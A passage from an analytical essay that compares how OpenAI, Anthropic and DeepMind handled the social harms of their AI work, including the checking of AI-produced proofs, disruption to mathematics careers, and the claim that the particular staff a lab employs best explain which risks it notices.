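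Douglas and colleagues also found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish the result the company had announced. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They point out that a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but experts must judge whether it proves the right thing. Those experts begin as graduate students, so if many of the people in the survey do leave, fewer experts will be available to check future proofs.

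OpenAI had foreseen part of this. According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the company gave each of its three big results of October 2026 to a group of outside experts, whose tasks included checking which earlier work the proof cited. This gave OpenAI a way to handle this kind of complaint, and it worked, though only after the announcement. The arrangement also left five people to decide when their whole field could see the material. They held it back during their review, which caused a controversy, then released the rest and said the physics community should set such policies through open discussion.

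Not everyone regards the upheaval as a harm. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) accept that it brings serious losses, but they want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on who proved what first. Universities could hire people for their judgement and understanding, and test these through talks and oral examinations. That might be a better way to run mathematics, but it does little for someone who needs a job next year from a department that still judges candidates by how many papers they have published.

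All this happened at OpenAI, which most people would call product-first, and at Anthropic, which is hard to classify. Both labs disrupted a science without a science-first promise. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had come close to predicting this in their 2021 list. They worried that language models could be used to profit from artists' ideas without breaking copyright law, and added that the same might happen to scientific work.

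### Capabilities, promises or people

Capabilities best explain which harms occurred. Any model good enough at mathematics can unsettle mathematicians, and some people will depend too much on any popular chatbot. Capabilities probably also influence what a lab chooses to study, since DeepMind was developing its own language models around the time it published the 2021 list.

The kinds of models that labs build don't explain which labs notice the risks. The makers of more than a thousand specialised models had reason to think about biological risk, but very few documented doing so. Labs' promises don't explain it either. One lab that promised scientific progress warned about misplaced trust and manipulation before it had a public chatbot, while another, which promised everyone a personal AI, arranged for experts to check whether it had given physicists proper credit.

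The staff explanation fits more of the evidence. Of the 23 people who wrote DeepMind's 2021 list, 11 also worked on the 2024 study of assistants. They were already interested in users in 2021, before the lab merged with Google Brain and Google released Gemini to the public, and in 2024 they were still asking about trust, manipulation and human-like machines. One of them, Conor Griffin, also co-wrote the account of biosecurity for AlphaFold 3.

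This doesn't make staff a fully independent cause, because somebody at DeepMind chose to hire and keep them. The founders' fear of AGI may have made them readier to pay for such work, and Google's money certainly made it easier. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a similar kind of capability and an equally sincere wish to cure disease, but in 2021 it had nobody whose job was to ask how its work could go wrong.
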